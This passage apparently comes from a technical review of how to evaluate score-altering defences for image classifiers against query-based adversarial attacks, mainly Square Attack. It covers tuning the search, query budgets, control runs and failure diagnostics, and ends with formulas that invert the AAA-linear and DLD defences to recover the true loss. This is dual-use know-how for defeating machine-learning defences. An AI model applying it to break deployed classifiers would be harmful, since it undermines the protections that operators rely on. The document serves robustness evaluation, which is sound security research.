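With p = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the average rises by only 0.2 for each unit of true loss, while single answers jump between two values r apart. The attacker would need about 420 readings of each image to tell a true loss of 4 from one of 3 with 5% error. If h were larger than p, the average would fall as the true loss rose, and more readings would make the attacker more certain of the wrong order.

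Fu and colleagues describe an attack that needs far fewer queries. The attacker repeats the query until two different answers have appeared, then keeps the larger one. That answer comes from the upper branch, which always rises with the true loss, so a greedy search on it doesn't get stuck.

The cost depends on how long the second answer takes to appear. The first query shows the upper branch with probability p, after which the lower one takes 1/(1 − p) further queries on average. With probability 1 − p it shows the lower branch, and the upper one takes 1/p further queries. The expected total is

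$$E[X] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

For p = 0.5 this is 3. Fu and colleagues give 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5, and don't show the steps. Their formula is larger by 2 for every p. A direct check supports 3. After the first query, each further query has an even chance of showing the other branch, so it takes two more on average, or three in total.

At 3 queries per image, a budget of 2,500 queries covers about 830 proposals instead of 500. The attacker can use even fewer queries by rejecting a proposal as soon as any answer exceeds the current image's upper value, which cuts the average for worse proposals to 2 queries. The standard attack breaks nearly every image on an undefended WideResNet-50 with 2,500 single queries, so several hundred trap-free comparisons should break most images.

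Because of this weakness, Fu and colleagues made the deterministic version their default. Repeating a query to it reveals nothing new. They didn't test the random version against the repeated-query attack, so its reported accuracies apply only to attackers who query each proposal once.

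## Setting the parameters and the query budget

Every acceptance rule contains numbers that the evaluator has to choose, and a poor choice can make a good rule look useless. Fu and colleagues publish one set of values for their adaptive tactics:

| Parameter | Published setting |
|---|---|
| Stagnation threshold | 23 consecutive rejections |
| Fixed acceptance rate | 0.5 |
| Starting temperature | 25 |
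| Cooling factor | 0.997 per proposal |
| Reheating | After 20 consecutive rejections |
| Runs per experiment | One, with one random seed |

They say they chose these values by experiment, to favour the attacker. They don't list the values they rejected or say which images and defence they tuned on, and they give the same settings for every model and defence. We can calculate what these settings do over 2,500 queries, and where other values would probably work better for the attacker.

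### Logging typical changes in the loss

All of these parameters depend on how much one proposal changes the loss and how often a proposal improves it. The evaluator can calculate both from the log of true and observed losses described earlier, but should do so separately for each size of square, because Square Attack makes much smaller changes late in a run than at the start.

How much smaller the change in loss becomes depends on the model. In a simplified analysis, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a square of one colour changes the loss in proportion to its area if the slope of the loss has the same sign across the whole square. If the sign varies at random from pixel to pixel, much of the effect cancels, and by similar reasoning the change grows only in proportion to the square's side. The schedule halves the area eight times, which cuts it by a factor of 256 and the side by a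 factor of 16. A typical change at the end of the run should therefore be between 1/256 and 1/16 of its size at the start, so a parameter that suits the first 50 queries is unlikely to suit the last 500.

For each square size, three quantities are enough: the typical change in true loss, the share of proposals that lower the true loss, and the distribution of rises in observed loss. The last must be measured on the defended model. On DLD, a tiny step can cross from one branch to the other and raise the observed loss by several units, so these rises do not necessarily shrink as the squares get smaller.

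### The stagnation threshold

The reverse tactic switches direction after t consecutive rejections. Suppose that the current direction is right and that the search would accept a share a of the proposals. The chance that the next t proposals all fail, so that the search abandons the right direction, is

$$P(\text{false switch}) = (1-a)^t.$$

At t = 23, the chance of a false switch is 9% when 10% of proposals improve, 31% when 5% do, and 63% when 2% do. This risk recurs after every accepted proposal. If the search needs 20 more improvements and 10% of proposals improve, the chance of at least one false switch is 84%.

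To hold the risk at 5% per acceptance, t has to be roughly 3/a:

| Proposals that improve | False switch at t = 23 | Threshold for a 5% risk | Queries spent on five stalls at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 31% | 59 | 295 |
| 2% | 63% | 149 | 745 |

When improvements are rare, it is better to set the threshold too long than too short. A long threshold wastes queries whenever the search really is stuck, and five stalls at t = 149 would use 30% of a 2,500-query budget. But a false switch usually does more harm, because the search can lose a long stretch of progress before it turns round again.

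The Pendulum results also support a higher threshold. Dashtbani and colleagues got a success rate 6.5 points higher with a threshold of 10 than with 5. If 10% of proposals improve, a threshold of 10 gives false switches 35% of the time, compared with 59% for a threshold of 5. They tried no other values, so a threshold of 30 or 60 might have done even better with their budget of 10,000 queries.

The value of a can rise or fall as the squares shrink. Improvements become rarer as the image gets more adversarial, but smaller steps are less likely to overshoot, which is one reason to shrink the squares. The evaluator can set a separate threshold of about 3/a for each square size and fix this schedule before the test.

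Waiting to change direction does the most harm at the start. With 2,500 queries, the first two halvings come by query 13, so if a search stalls immediately and waits for 23 rejections, its squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 25 before it first changes direction. A short first threshold, or a square schedule that starts only after the first switch, would keep the large squares available for the new direction.

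### The fixed acceptance rate

If a share b of proposals look better and the fixed acceptance rate is q, the fraction of accepted moves that look better is

$$\frac{b}{b+q(1-b)}.$$

A rate of 0.5 doubles the odds that an accepted move looks better, compared with accepting everything. That is a useful bias when half of the proposals look better, but it hardly matters when few do:

| Proposals that look better | Accepted moves that look better, q = 0.5 | The same in a pure random walk | Break-even rate |
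|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 0.053 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 2% | 0.020 |

When 2% of proposals look better, the search accepts about 25 that look worse for every one that looks better. The scores still influence the search slightly, but in practice it moves at random, and this setting makes the attack much weaker on undefended models.

The last column gives the break-even rate, b/(1 − b), at which accepted setbacks cancel accepted improvements if both are equally large. Above this rate, the observed loss drifts upwards. An attacker facing a trap may want some upward drift, because a lower rate also slows the escape. At q = 0.1, the search rejects nine out of ten of the apparent setbacks that could lead it out of a DLD trap. A sensible sweep of q would therefore run from the break-even rate up to 0.5, for example 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and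 0.5.

A high q is riskier when the squares are large, because the rule ignores how much worse a square makes the result. One wrongly accepted square at the start changes 5% of the image. The evaluator could keep q near zero so that the search uses its largest squares greedily, then raise q after the first stall so that it begins to explore.

### The starting temperature and the cooling factor

With a cooling factor of 0.997, the temperature after n proposals is 25 × 0.997ⁿ, unless the search reheats. It halves every 231 proposals and reaches 1 after about 1,070. The next table shows the temperature and the square size on an image 224 pixels wide, just after each of the later halvings in the square-size schedule. The last three columns give the chance of accepting a rise of the stated size.

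| Query | Side of square | Temperature | Rise of 0.1 | Rise of 1 | Rise of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 25 | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| 250 | 13 | 11.8 | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| 500 | 9 | 5.6 | 98% | 84% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1.2 | 92% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 1,500 | 4 | 0.28 | 70% | 3% | about 0 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.06 | 20% | about 0 | about 0 |

The two schedules work against each other. For the first 500 queries, the search accepts at least 84% of the proposals that look worse by 1 unit or less, so it is close to a random walk while its squares are most powerful. By the time it becomes selective, the squares are at most six pixels wide and each covers less than 0.1% of the image.

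A standard recipe in the annealing literature sets the starting temperature from a target acceptance rate instead. The attacker measures the typical rise Δ among proposals that look worse, chooses the share χ of them to accept at the start, and sets

$$T_0 = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(1/\chi)}.$$

For a target acceptance rate of 80% and a typical rise of 1, this gives a temperature of 4.5. Fu and colleagues' temperature of 25 gives 80% acceptance only if the typical rise is 5.6, which is nearly a whole interval of AAA-linear or DLD, so it fits the largest jumps these defences produce within an interval. If the typical rise is 1, the search takes about 570 queries to cool from 25 to 4.5, nearly a quarter of the budget.

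The recipe can set the temperature too high on DLD, where small rises along one branch mix with large jumps between branches. Suppose that half of the rises are 0.1 and half are 4. The average is 2.05, so for a target of 50% the formula gives a temperature of 3.0. The search would then accept 61% of the rises, and lowering that to 50% would require a temperature of about 1.5. It is safer to average exp(−Δ/T) over all the logged rises and adjust T until the average equals the target.

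High targets such as 80% are also meant for long runs, in which the search should become independent of its starting point. An attacker with 2,500 queries can't use many of them for that, and Square Attack's stripes already provide a random start, so the sweep should also include targets of 20% and 50%.

The temperature must be in the same units as the loss. If the interface returns probabilities, the margin can't exceed 1, and a search at T = 25 accepts at least 96% of all proposals that keep the original label. An evaluator who copies the published settings into an attack on probabilities would be testing a search that accepts these proposals almost regardless of their loss for most of the run.

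The cooling factor follows from the temperatures at either end and the number of proposals M between them:

$$c = \left(\frac{T_{\text{end}}}{T_0}\right)^{1/M}.$$

For a typical rise of 1, lowering the acceptance rate from 80% to 1% means cooling the temperature from 4.5 to 0.22. This requires a cooling factor of 0.9988 per query over all 2,500 queries, or 0.9964 for each of three cycles of about 830 queries. Fu and colleagues' factor of 0.997 covers the same range in about 1,000 queries, which is reasonable for a search with two or three cycles. Their starting temperature is more doubtful.

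### Reheating

At high temperatures, the search almost never rejects 20 proposals in a row, so the reheating rule has no effect early in the run. If every proposal looks worse by 1 unit, the first reheating comes at around query 1,300. If every proposal looks worse by only 0.1, it comes at around query 2,100. In that case, the temperature returns to 25 with 400 queries left and falls only to about 7.5 by the end, where the search still accepts 99% of rises of 0.1. The rest of the attack is therefore a random walk with the smallest squares.

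A better rule would set the reheating temperature from the rises logged at the current square size. The attacker could also enlarge the squares again at each reheating, so that the search has a realistic chance of leaving the region where it got stuck. The attacker can choose the number of rejections before reheating with the same formula as the stagnation threshold. If a cold search still accepts 10% of proposals, 20 rejections in a row will follow an acceptance 12% of the time, even though the search isn't stuck.

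### A tuning procedure

The evaluator can turn these calculations into a procedure:

1. Set aside two groups of correctly classified inputs, one for tuning and one for the final test, with no input in both.
2. On the tuning inputs, log the changes in true and observed loss for each square size.
3. Choose a range for each parameter from the log: thresholds from about 1/a to 3/a, acceptance rates from break-even to 0.5, starting temperatures for several target rates, and cooling factors for one to three cycles.
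4. Sweep these ranges separately for each defence, at the query budget planned for the test. Include the size of the first squares in the sweep.
5. Fix the best setting of each tactic in writing.
6. Run every tactic once on the test inputs with each of several seeds, and report the average and the spread.

Each defence needs its own parameter sweep because the defences distort the loss differently. A temperature that suits DLD's jumps may be far too high for AAA-sine. A shared setting will weaken the attack most against the defence it fits worst, making that defence look stronger than it is.

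Choosing the parameters on inputs separate from the test inputs prevents the sweep from exaggerating the attack's strength. Suppose 20 settings are equally strong, but chance moves each measured accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look nearly 4 points stronger than it is. An evaluator who tries all 20 settings on each test input, and counts the attack as successful if any of them works, has also used 20 times the stated query budget.

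A small sweep can detect only large differences between settings. If two settings give different outcomes on 20% of 200 tuning images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than 6 points is weak evidence that one setting is better. Every setting should therefore run on the same images, and the best ones should then run on more images.

The random seed affects the results less than the choice of settings, but one run isn't enough to rank similar tactics. If the attack succeeds half of the time on each of 200 test images and always gives the same result on the other 800, accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Averaging over five seeds reduces this to 0.3 points, but doesn't reduce the error from testing a particular sample of images.

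The sweep should include the size of the first squares, because even Andriushchenko and colleagues, who designed Square Attack, varied it. Their first squares covered 5% of the image in ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet models, 30% against two defences that hide the gradient, and 80% against handwritten-digit classifiers whose training had included adversarial examples.

### Searching for attacks automatically

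Sweeping by hand becomes slow once the evaluator varies the tactic, the loss and the square schedule together. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), a tool that automates this kind of search. It treats an attack as a combination of a basic attack with its parameters, a loss function, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack.

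The search saves time by testing most candidates on only a few inputs. It tries 64 attacks on 100 inputs each, using the results so far to choose the next parameters. It runs the best 16 on 200 inputs, then the best 4 on 400, and picks the best one. That takes 11,200 runs of an attack on an input, whereas testing all 64 candidates on 10,000 inputs would take 640,000. The tool then removes the inputs on which that attack succeeded and repeats the search on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

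Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of them, and did about as well on the others. Tuning also helped by itself, as the best tuned configuration was 5.5% stronger on average than four basic attacks at their default parameters.

The tool can't be used unchanged for score-altering defences. Yao and colleagues assume access to the model's implementation, and one of their network changes deletes a defensive layer. In one case this was Reverse Sigmoid, which returns deceptive scores, and removing it was the main reason accuracy fell from 15.3% under AutoAttack to 5.2%. An attacker with only remote access can't delete a layer. The tool's search space includes Square Attack, but only with its greedy rule, so the tool couldn't have found the reverse tactic. It also starts with squares covering 50% to 90%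 of the image, a range that excludes the 5% used on ImageNet.

An evaluator could keep the tool's search method but use it to search over acceptance rules and their parameters, with a limit on queries instead of seconds. Yao and colleagues break ties between attacks by the loss they reach, which helps when two candidates perform equally well on 100 inputs. Here the tie-breaker should be the lowest true loss reached at any point in the run, because the observed loss is misleading and a search that accepts worse images may end far from its best one.

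Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded instead that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they broke thirteen published defences and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. This conflicts only partly with the view of Yao and colleagues, who claim to automate the trial and error but leave new types of attack to experts. Their results fit this division. On one defence, their tool, A³, reduced accuracy to 3.1%, while a hand-made attack reduced it to 0%. In 2026, Fu and colleagues still cited A³ as the example of automated attack design.

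### How many queries to allow

A budget is large enough for an evaluation when a larger one would hardly change the result. The evaluator can check this by plotting accuracy under attack against the number of queries, with one curve for each tactic. The budget can be considered sufficient if doubling it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point for every tactic. Fu and colleagues plot success rates during the attack for WideResNet-50, but only for the tactic that was strongest against each defence by the end. Curves for different tactics can cross, because a greedy search makes its gains early and a search with stalls or a hot phase makes them late.

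A curve can flatten because the search is trapped, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the defence is robust. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran plain Square Attack on AAA-sine with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 44.0%, 44.3%, 44.5% and 46.2% of images. An evaluator who looked only at this curve would have stopped at 1,000 queries, but the much slower Pendulum attack succeeded on far more images in their main test. The budget should therefore be large enough for the slowest tactic's curve to flatten, and every tactic should get the same budget.

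Too small a budget can also hide most of an attack's strength. One defence that Yao and colleagues tested was an adversarially trained network whose layers pass on only their largest values. It kept 63.6% accuracy when each attack had at most a few seconds per input, but 17.7% when the limit was 30 seconds. The first result alone would have looked like solid robustness. These figures don't carry over to query budgets, because the attacks had access to the model and the limit was on time.

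Square Attack complicates the plot of accuracy against queries because it shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the planned budget. At query 2,500, a run planned for 10,000 queries still uses squares about nine pixels wide, while a run planned for 2,500 has used three-pixel squares since query 2,000. The long run's accuracy at query 2,500 therefore doesn't show what an attacker with 2,500 queries could do. The evaluator should run each budget separately, with the square schedule, cooling factor and thresholds set for that budget.

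Several short runs may also beat one long run, since each restart gives the search new stripes and large squares. Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to 50 restarts of 20,000 queries against the adversarially trained digit classifiers, or up to a million queries per image. This reduced the accuracy of one classifier to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%. A million queries would be unrealistic for most remote attackers, but a smaller budget can also be split, for example into five runs of 500 queries instead of one of 2,500. The sweep should include such a split, with every restart counted against the same budget.

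## Checking whether the defence or a weak attack explains a failure

When a tuned attack leaves a defended model at 60% accuracy, the defence may have misled the search, or the search may have been too weak to break the model even without the defence. The accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator needs control runs, which repeat the attack under conditions where the right outcome is known.

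### Running every tactic without the defence

The simplest control is to run each tactic on the undefended model with the same images, budgets and settings. Fu and colleagues published these runs. The table shows the accuracy that each tactic left on the undefended model, followed by the accuracy that annealing left with DLD in place:

| Model and norm | Greedy | Reverse | Fixed rate | Annealing | Annealing against DLD |
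|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 1.6% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y, ℓ∞ | 3.1% | 6.9% | 32.4% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T, ℓ∞ | 15.1% | 39.1% | 56.7% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| WideResNet-50, ℓ2 | 8.1% | 16.2% | 50.6% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| RegNet-Y, ℓ2 | 8.7% | 15.5% | 54.9% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| MaxViT-T, ℓ2 | 18.5% | 37.3% | 70.0% | 81.6% | 81.5% |

Annealing does almost as badly without DLD as with it. Fu and colleagues present 60.9% accuracy as DLD's worst case on WideResNet-50, but annealing leaves 58.1% on the same model with no defence. The greedy attack leaves only 1.6% on that undefended model, so the weakness of annealing accounts for 56.5 of the 60.9 points and DLD adds only 2.8. Even those 2.8 points are uncertain. If 20% of the 1,000 images changed outcome between two equally strong runs, the difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points.

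The 60.9% figure is therefore only an upper limit on DLD's accuracy against an adaptive attacker. These runs can't show how far below it the real figure lies, or prove that a better attack could succeed within 2,500 queries. DLD still clearly misleads searches that rely on the scores, since it raises accuracy from 1.6% to 72.3% against the greedy rule and from 36.4% to 64.8% against the fixed rate.

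Annealing can't be used to rank the defences either, because AAA-sine and the lighter version of RND scored slightly below the undefended model on WideResNet-50. RND loses 2.6 points through its own errors, and chance may explain the rest.

The reverse tactic is nearly as strong as the greedy one on the undefended WideResNet-50 and RegNet-Y, so when it fails against DLD on those models, the defence is the likely reason. But on MaxViT-T, it leaves accuracy at 39.1% without a defence and 40.6% with AAA-linear, so almost all of AAA-linear's apparent protection there comes from the tactic's weakness. The tactic may be weak there because improvements are rarer on a more robust model and the search reverses too early.

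An ordinary attack can also be too weak to test a defence. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests on a WideResNet-50, accuracy after 2,500 queries of NES, the gradient-estimation attack, was 64.9% without a defence and 67.1% with AAA-linear. For Square Attack, the corresponding figures were 9.3% and 62.5%. Because NES was much weaker than Square Attack even without the defence, its result is very little evidence about AAA-linear, although a table of defended accuracies alone would make the defence look successful against NES.

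A control run checks only the attack rule it uses. Dashtbani and colleagues found that the standard Square Attack broke every image on an undefended ResNet-18, using 115 queries on average, so their generator and budget were strong enough. But that run didn't test the Pendulum rule. Pendulum failed on 18.6% of images against AAA-sine, and some of those failures may be due to early changes of direction rather than to the defence.

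A search that accepts every proposal and checks only the label is also a useful baseline. It ignores the scores, so with the same random seed it gives identical results with and without a defence that preserves labels. Any tactic that does no better than this baseline against the defended model is getting nothing useful from the scores. Annealing at Fu and colleagues' temperature may perform close to this baseline.

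### Controls for attacks built around one distortion

Some good adaptive attacks ought to fail on an undefended model. Chen and colleagues also ran their two adaptive searches on the undefended CIFAR-10 model with 100 queries. The table sets those results beside the defended accuracies given earlier:

| Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Square Attack | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
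| Bidirectional | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| Always opposite | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The opposite search left the undefended model's accuracy at 94.78%, the same as without any attack. This is expected, because the search moves towards images that the model classifies more securely. Yet it was the strongest of the three tactics against AAA-linear, which reverses the order of the losses. An evaluator who discarded every tactic that failed on the undefended model would therefore have missed the most effective one against AAA-linear.

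A better control for the opposite search is a fake defence that returns the negative of the true loss and leaves the label unchanged. The search should then accept the same images as the greedy attack on the undefended model, apart from ties, and reduce accuracy to about 39%. If it does, the code works, and the search's failure on AAA-sine must come from the shape of that defence's curve.

On the undefended model, accuracy was 18 points higher under the bidirectional search than under the standard attack, plausibly because the search divides its 100 queries between two directions. Adding AAA-linear raised accuracy under the bidirectional search by only another 6 points, while adding AAA-sine raised it by 20.

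The evaluator should also check that the defence's code doesn't unintentionally interfere with the attack. AAA can run with zero optimisation steps, which returns the original logits. Chen and colleagues report 39.38% for that setting, the same as for the undefended model, and 79.29% with 20 steps. For DLD, setting h = 0 and sending every loss to the upper branch makes the formula return the true loss. With either defence set this way and the same seed, the results should match the undefended run image by image.

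### Giving the attack the true loss

The evaluator can also keep the defence in place but let the greedy rule compare true losses. This shows how well the generator could perform if the attacker always recognised the better image. AAA and DLD preserve the label, so for them this search is the same as a greedy attack on the undefended model and needs no extra run. On WideResNet-50, the search leaves 1.6% accuracy, 59 points below the best published result against DLD. The gap is 63 points on RegNet-Y and 66 on MaxViT-T.

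These gaps show how much an attacker could gain from a better acceptance rule with the same squares. Restarts or a different generator might do better than the true-loss result, because a greedy search can get stuck even on the true loss.

A defence such as RND can change the label, so the two runs differ. The evaluator should guide the search with the true loss but count a success only if another class scores highest in the defended model's average output. Otherwise the control would count images that fool the undefended model but not the defended one.

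A graded version shows how much a tactic depends on accurate scores. Javeri and colleagues base their theory of GCD on a model that returns the true loss with some probability and the confusing one otherwise, and they predict the most confusion when that probability approaches zero. An evaluator can apply the same idea to each comparison, using the true losses of both images a quarter, half or three quarters of the time. (Both losses must come from the same version, since comparing a true loss with a distorted one would create new errors.)

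We know the two ends of this curve for DLD on WideResNet-50. Between fully distorted and fully true comparisons, accuracy falls by 71 points for the greedy rule, 66 for the reverse tactic, 28 for the fixed rate and 3 for annealing. A nearly flat curve means better scores wouldn't help the tactic, so its settings need changing before anyone draws conclusions about the defence.

The true loss can also help diagnose a single failed search. The evaluator resumes the search from the image where it stalled, using true losses for a few hundred more queries. If the label soon changes, the distorted scores had caused the stall. If the search still makes no progress, its squares may have become too small, which the evaluator can check by repeating the test with the original square sizes.

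### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a test that removes this possibility by building a model with a known adversarial example. It works as follows for each image:

1. Sample some slightly altered images well inside the perturbation budget, and others exactly at its edge.
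2. Run all of them through every layer of the classifier except the last, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the clean and slightly altered images and one for the images at the edge. Skip the image if the layer can't separate the two groups perfectly.
4. Scale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on this new model and record whether it changes the label.
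6. Try about as many random images from within the budget as the attack made queries, to see how easy the task is.

Every image at the edge is an adversarial example by construction, so a strong attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images, and the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed. One attack found an adversarial example on only 4% of images because its code let some of the model's internal statistics change while it ran. After they fixed this and increased the steps from 20 to 75, the attack found one on every image, and the defence's accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

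Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation aimed it at the predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the test was too easy, because random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images. The suggested remedy for an easy test is to start with its hardest version, make it easier until the attack finds nearly every planted example, and then check that random guessing does much worse.

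For defences that preserve the label, we often don't need to plant anything. The greedy attack found adversarial examples for 98.4% of the images on the undefended WideResNet-50, and all of them also fool the model with DLD. Annealing broke 39.1% of the images, which is at most 40% of those with a known adversarial example and would be far below the pass mark on the real model. The reverse tactic against AAA-linear reaches about 79%.

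When the defence is AAA or DLD, a failed planted test doesn't necessarily mean that the attack is too weak. These defences only make adversarial examples harder to find, so the attack may fail because the defence is working. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, take a failed test as proof that the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The evaluator should therefore run the planted test with the defence switched off and then on. If the attack passes only with the defence off, its code works, but either its rule is wrong for this defence or the defence really does hide the example. No planted test can rule out the possibility that a better rule would find it.

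The test also needs some changes before it suits Square Attack and score-altering defences:

- Square Attack's opening stripes shift nearly every value by the full budget, so they may already resemble the images at the edge and change the label without any search. Adding several hundred striped images to the clean image's class would make the task harder.
- The clean image's margin should cover as many of the defence's intervals as before. If retraining shrinks a margin of 15 to 5, a search against AAA has one interval to cross instead of three.
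- GCD needs more than two classes. With only two, every probability vector it can return has a loss gradient along the same line in logit space, so the defence can't choose a sideways direction.

An easier test of the acceptance rule starts from a successful run on the undefended model. The evaluator undoes the last 1, 5 or 20 accepted squares, then continues the attack with the defence on. If the attack fails even one square from success, the problem is probably near the point where the label changes. If it fails only from 20 squares back, it is getting stuck earlier in the run.

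### Signs of a failed search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks for gradient-based attacks. Most of them also work for query attacks, with some changes:

| Indicator | Original check | Version for a query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Not applicable, but count proposals whose observed loss exactly equals the current one |
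| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 very close images | Measure changes over the attack's own squares, and repeat identical queries |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Use unchanged |
| Incomplete optimisation | The lowest loss so far is still falling during the last 10 steps | Use the true loss and a longer stretch of the run |
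| Transfer failure | An image fools the substitute model but not the target | Compare the labels of the defended and undefended models |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no perturbation limit | Raise the perturbation budget in stages |

Silent success, where an attack finds a successful image but doesn't return it, matters most for the fixed-rate rule and annealing, because both can move away from that image. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in a standard gradient attack as implemented in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. In the original evaluation of one defence, it affected 33% of the images.

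The check for incomplete optimisation must cover a long run of proposals because random search rarely finds an improvement. If 2% of proposals lower the true loss, a run of ten will contain no improvement 82% of the time, even when the search is still making progress. For a run of 250, that falls to less than 1%. The check must also use the true loss, because the observed loss can be close to zero when AAA-linear has trapped the search.

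Transfer failure should never occur with DLD, so even one case points to a mistake in the code, such as different image rounding in the two models. With RND, the noise itself can cause transfer failure. The unstable predictions indicator is a reason to use averaging only if repeated queries give different answers, because a deterministic defence such as DLD can also trigger it.

Raising the perturbation budget is a particularly good way to check whether an attack fails because its search is weak. Chen and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 2.5 and ran Square Attack for 2,500 queries at each budget. The undefended model's accuracy under attack fell from 18.75% at the smaller budget to 0.01% at the larger one, while with AAA-linear it fell only from 92.63% to 63.46%. At the larger budget, almost every image has an adversarial example that Square Attack's square-shaped changes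 can reach, so the 63.46% reflects the search failing to find these examples.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still exist when none of the indicators fires. With score-altering defences, the evaluator should combine the indicators with the control runs:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high with and without the defence | The tactic is too weak | Retune it, and compare it with a search that accepts everything |
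| The tactic works without the defence but fails with it | The defence misleads the acceptance rule | Count the acceptance errors and try another rule |
| The tactic fails without the defence but works against one defence | The tactic suits one kind of distortion | Run it on a fake defence with that distortion |
| A greedy search on the true loss also fails | The generator is weak or a budget is too small | Try another generator, more queries and restarts |
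| A stalled search recovers with the true loss | The observed losses trapped it | Change direction or accept some worse candidates |
| A stalled search recovers only with larger squares | The squares shrank too early | Delay the square schedule or restart |
| The defended model scores below the undefended one | Chance, or label changes by the defence | Use more seeds and measure accuracy without an attack |
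| Accuracy stays high as the perturbation budget grows | The search is stuck | Run the true-loss control at each budget |
| The final image fails after an earlier success | The code discards successful images | Check the label after every query |
| Results change when the defence returns the true scores | There is a bug in the defence's code or the logging | Compare the two models' scores image by image |

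## Attackers who know the defence or do without its scores

The tactics tested so far use little or no information about the defence. An attacker who had read the defence's code could do more. Knowledge of the defence would be unnecessary for an attacker who ignored the scores. Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should assume that the attacker has read the code.

### What the attacker knows

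Chen and colleagues give adaptive attacks little weight because a real attacker would first have to use queries and effort to discover the defence. Security engineers usually start from Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Tramèr and colleagues took the same approach to white-box defences, designing each attack with full knowledge of its target.

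Chen and colleagues are right that many attackers will run a published tool with its default settings. For those attackers, the 80.59% accuracy that AAA-linear kept after 2,500 queries of Square Attack is a fair estimate. Their argument about the effort discovery takes is weaker, because the attacker only has to do it once per model and can then attack any number of images. If discovery takes 1,000 queries and the attacker has 1,000 images, it adds an average of one query per image.

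Discovering the defence may not take that many queries. An attacker could blend a cat photograph into a fox photograph in 200 small steps and plot the margin at each one. An undefended model's margin should change fairly gradually along the way, so the sudden jumps caused by AAA-linear or DLD would stand out. The code and default settings for both defences are also public.

Kerckhoffs's principle sets a stronger standard, that a defence should still work after attackers learn its method. The principle doesn't predict what a typical attacker will do, and a defence that fails this standard may still stop most attacks. It also doesn't require giving the attacker the model's parameters, which would let them compute gradients directly and make altering the scores useless.

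The defence papers make inconsistent assumptions about what the attacker knows. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows their defence and its implementation, but not the random factor drawn for each query, which serves as the secret key. Fu and colleagues rejected the random version of DLD because an attacker who knew the defence could beat it by repeating queries, but they tested the deterministic version only with tactics that don't use its formula.

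### Decoding the published maps

For two of the published maps, an attacker who knows the formula can calculate the true loss from a single answer. AAA-linear reflects each interval about its middle, so reflecting the answer again undoes the defence. If D is the observed loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = 2\lfloor D/\tau \rfloor\,\tau + \tau - D,$$

except exactly at the borders between intervals. With τ = 6, an observed loss of 3.2 gives a true loss of 2.8. The attacker needs to know only τ.

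DLD looks harder because it has two branches, but their values never mix. Within an interval that starts at b, the lower branch returns values between b and b + hτ, and the upper branch returns values from b + hτ up to b + τ. The answer itself therefore shows which branch produced it. If s is the observed loss minus b, the true loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{s-h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } s \geq h\tau \text{ (upper branch)}, \\[2ex] b + \tau - \dfrac{s}{h} & \text{if } s < h\tau \text{ (lower branch)}. \end{cases}$$

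With the published settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the dividing line is 1.8 above the bottom of the interval:

| Observed loss | Bottom of interval | Distance above it | Branch | Decoded true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Lower | 6 − 0.6/0.3 = 4 |
| 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 | Upper | 2.1/0.7 = 3 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | Lower | 6 − 0.03/0.3 = 5.9 |
| 8.15 | 6 | 2.15 | Upper | 6 + 0.35/0.7 = 6.5 |

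The attacker doesn't need to know the set S, which decides the branch. The random version is no safer, because the attacker can still decode each response. For a true loss of 4, it returns either 0.6 or 4.6, and the attacker can recover 4 from either value without the repeated queries that Fu and colleagues describe.

An attacker who knows τ and h can tell which branch of DLD an answer comes from, whereas Fu and colleagues base the defence's protection on the assumption that the attacker cannot.

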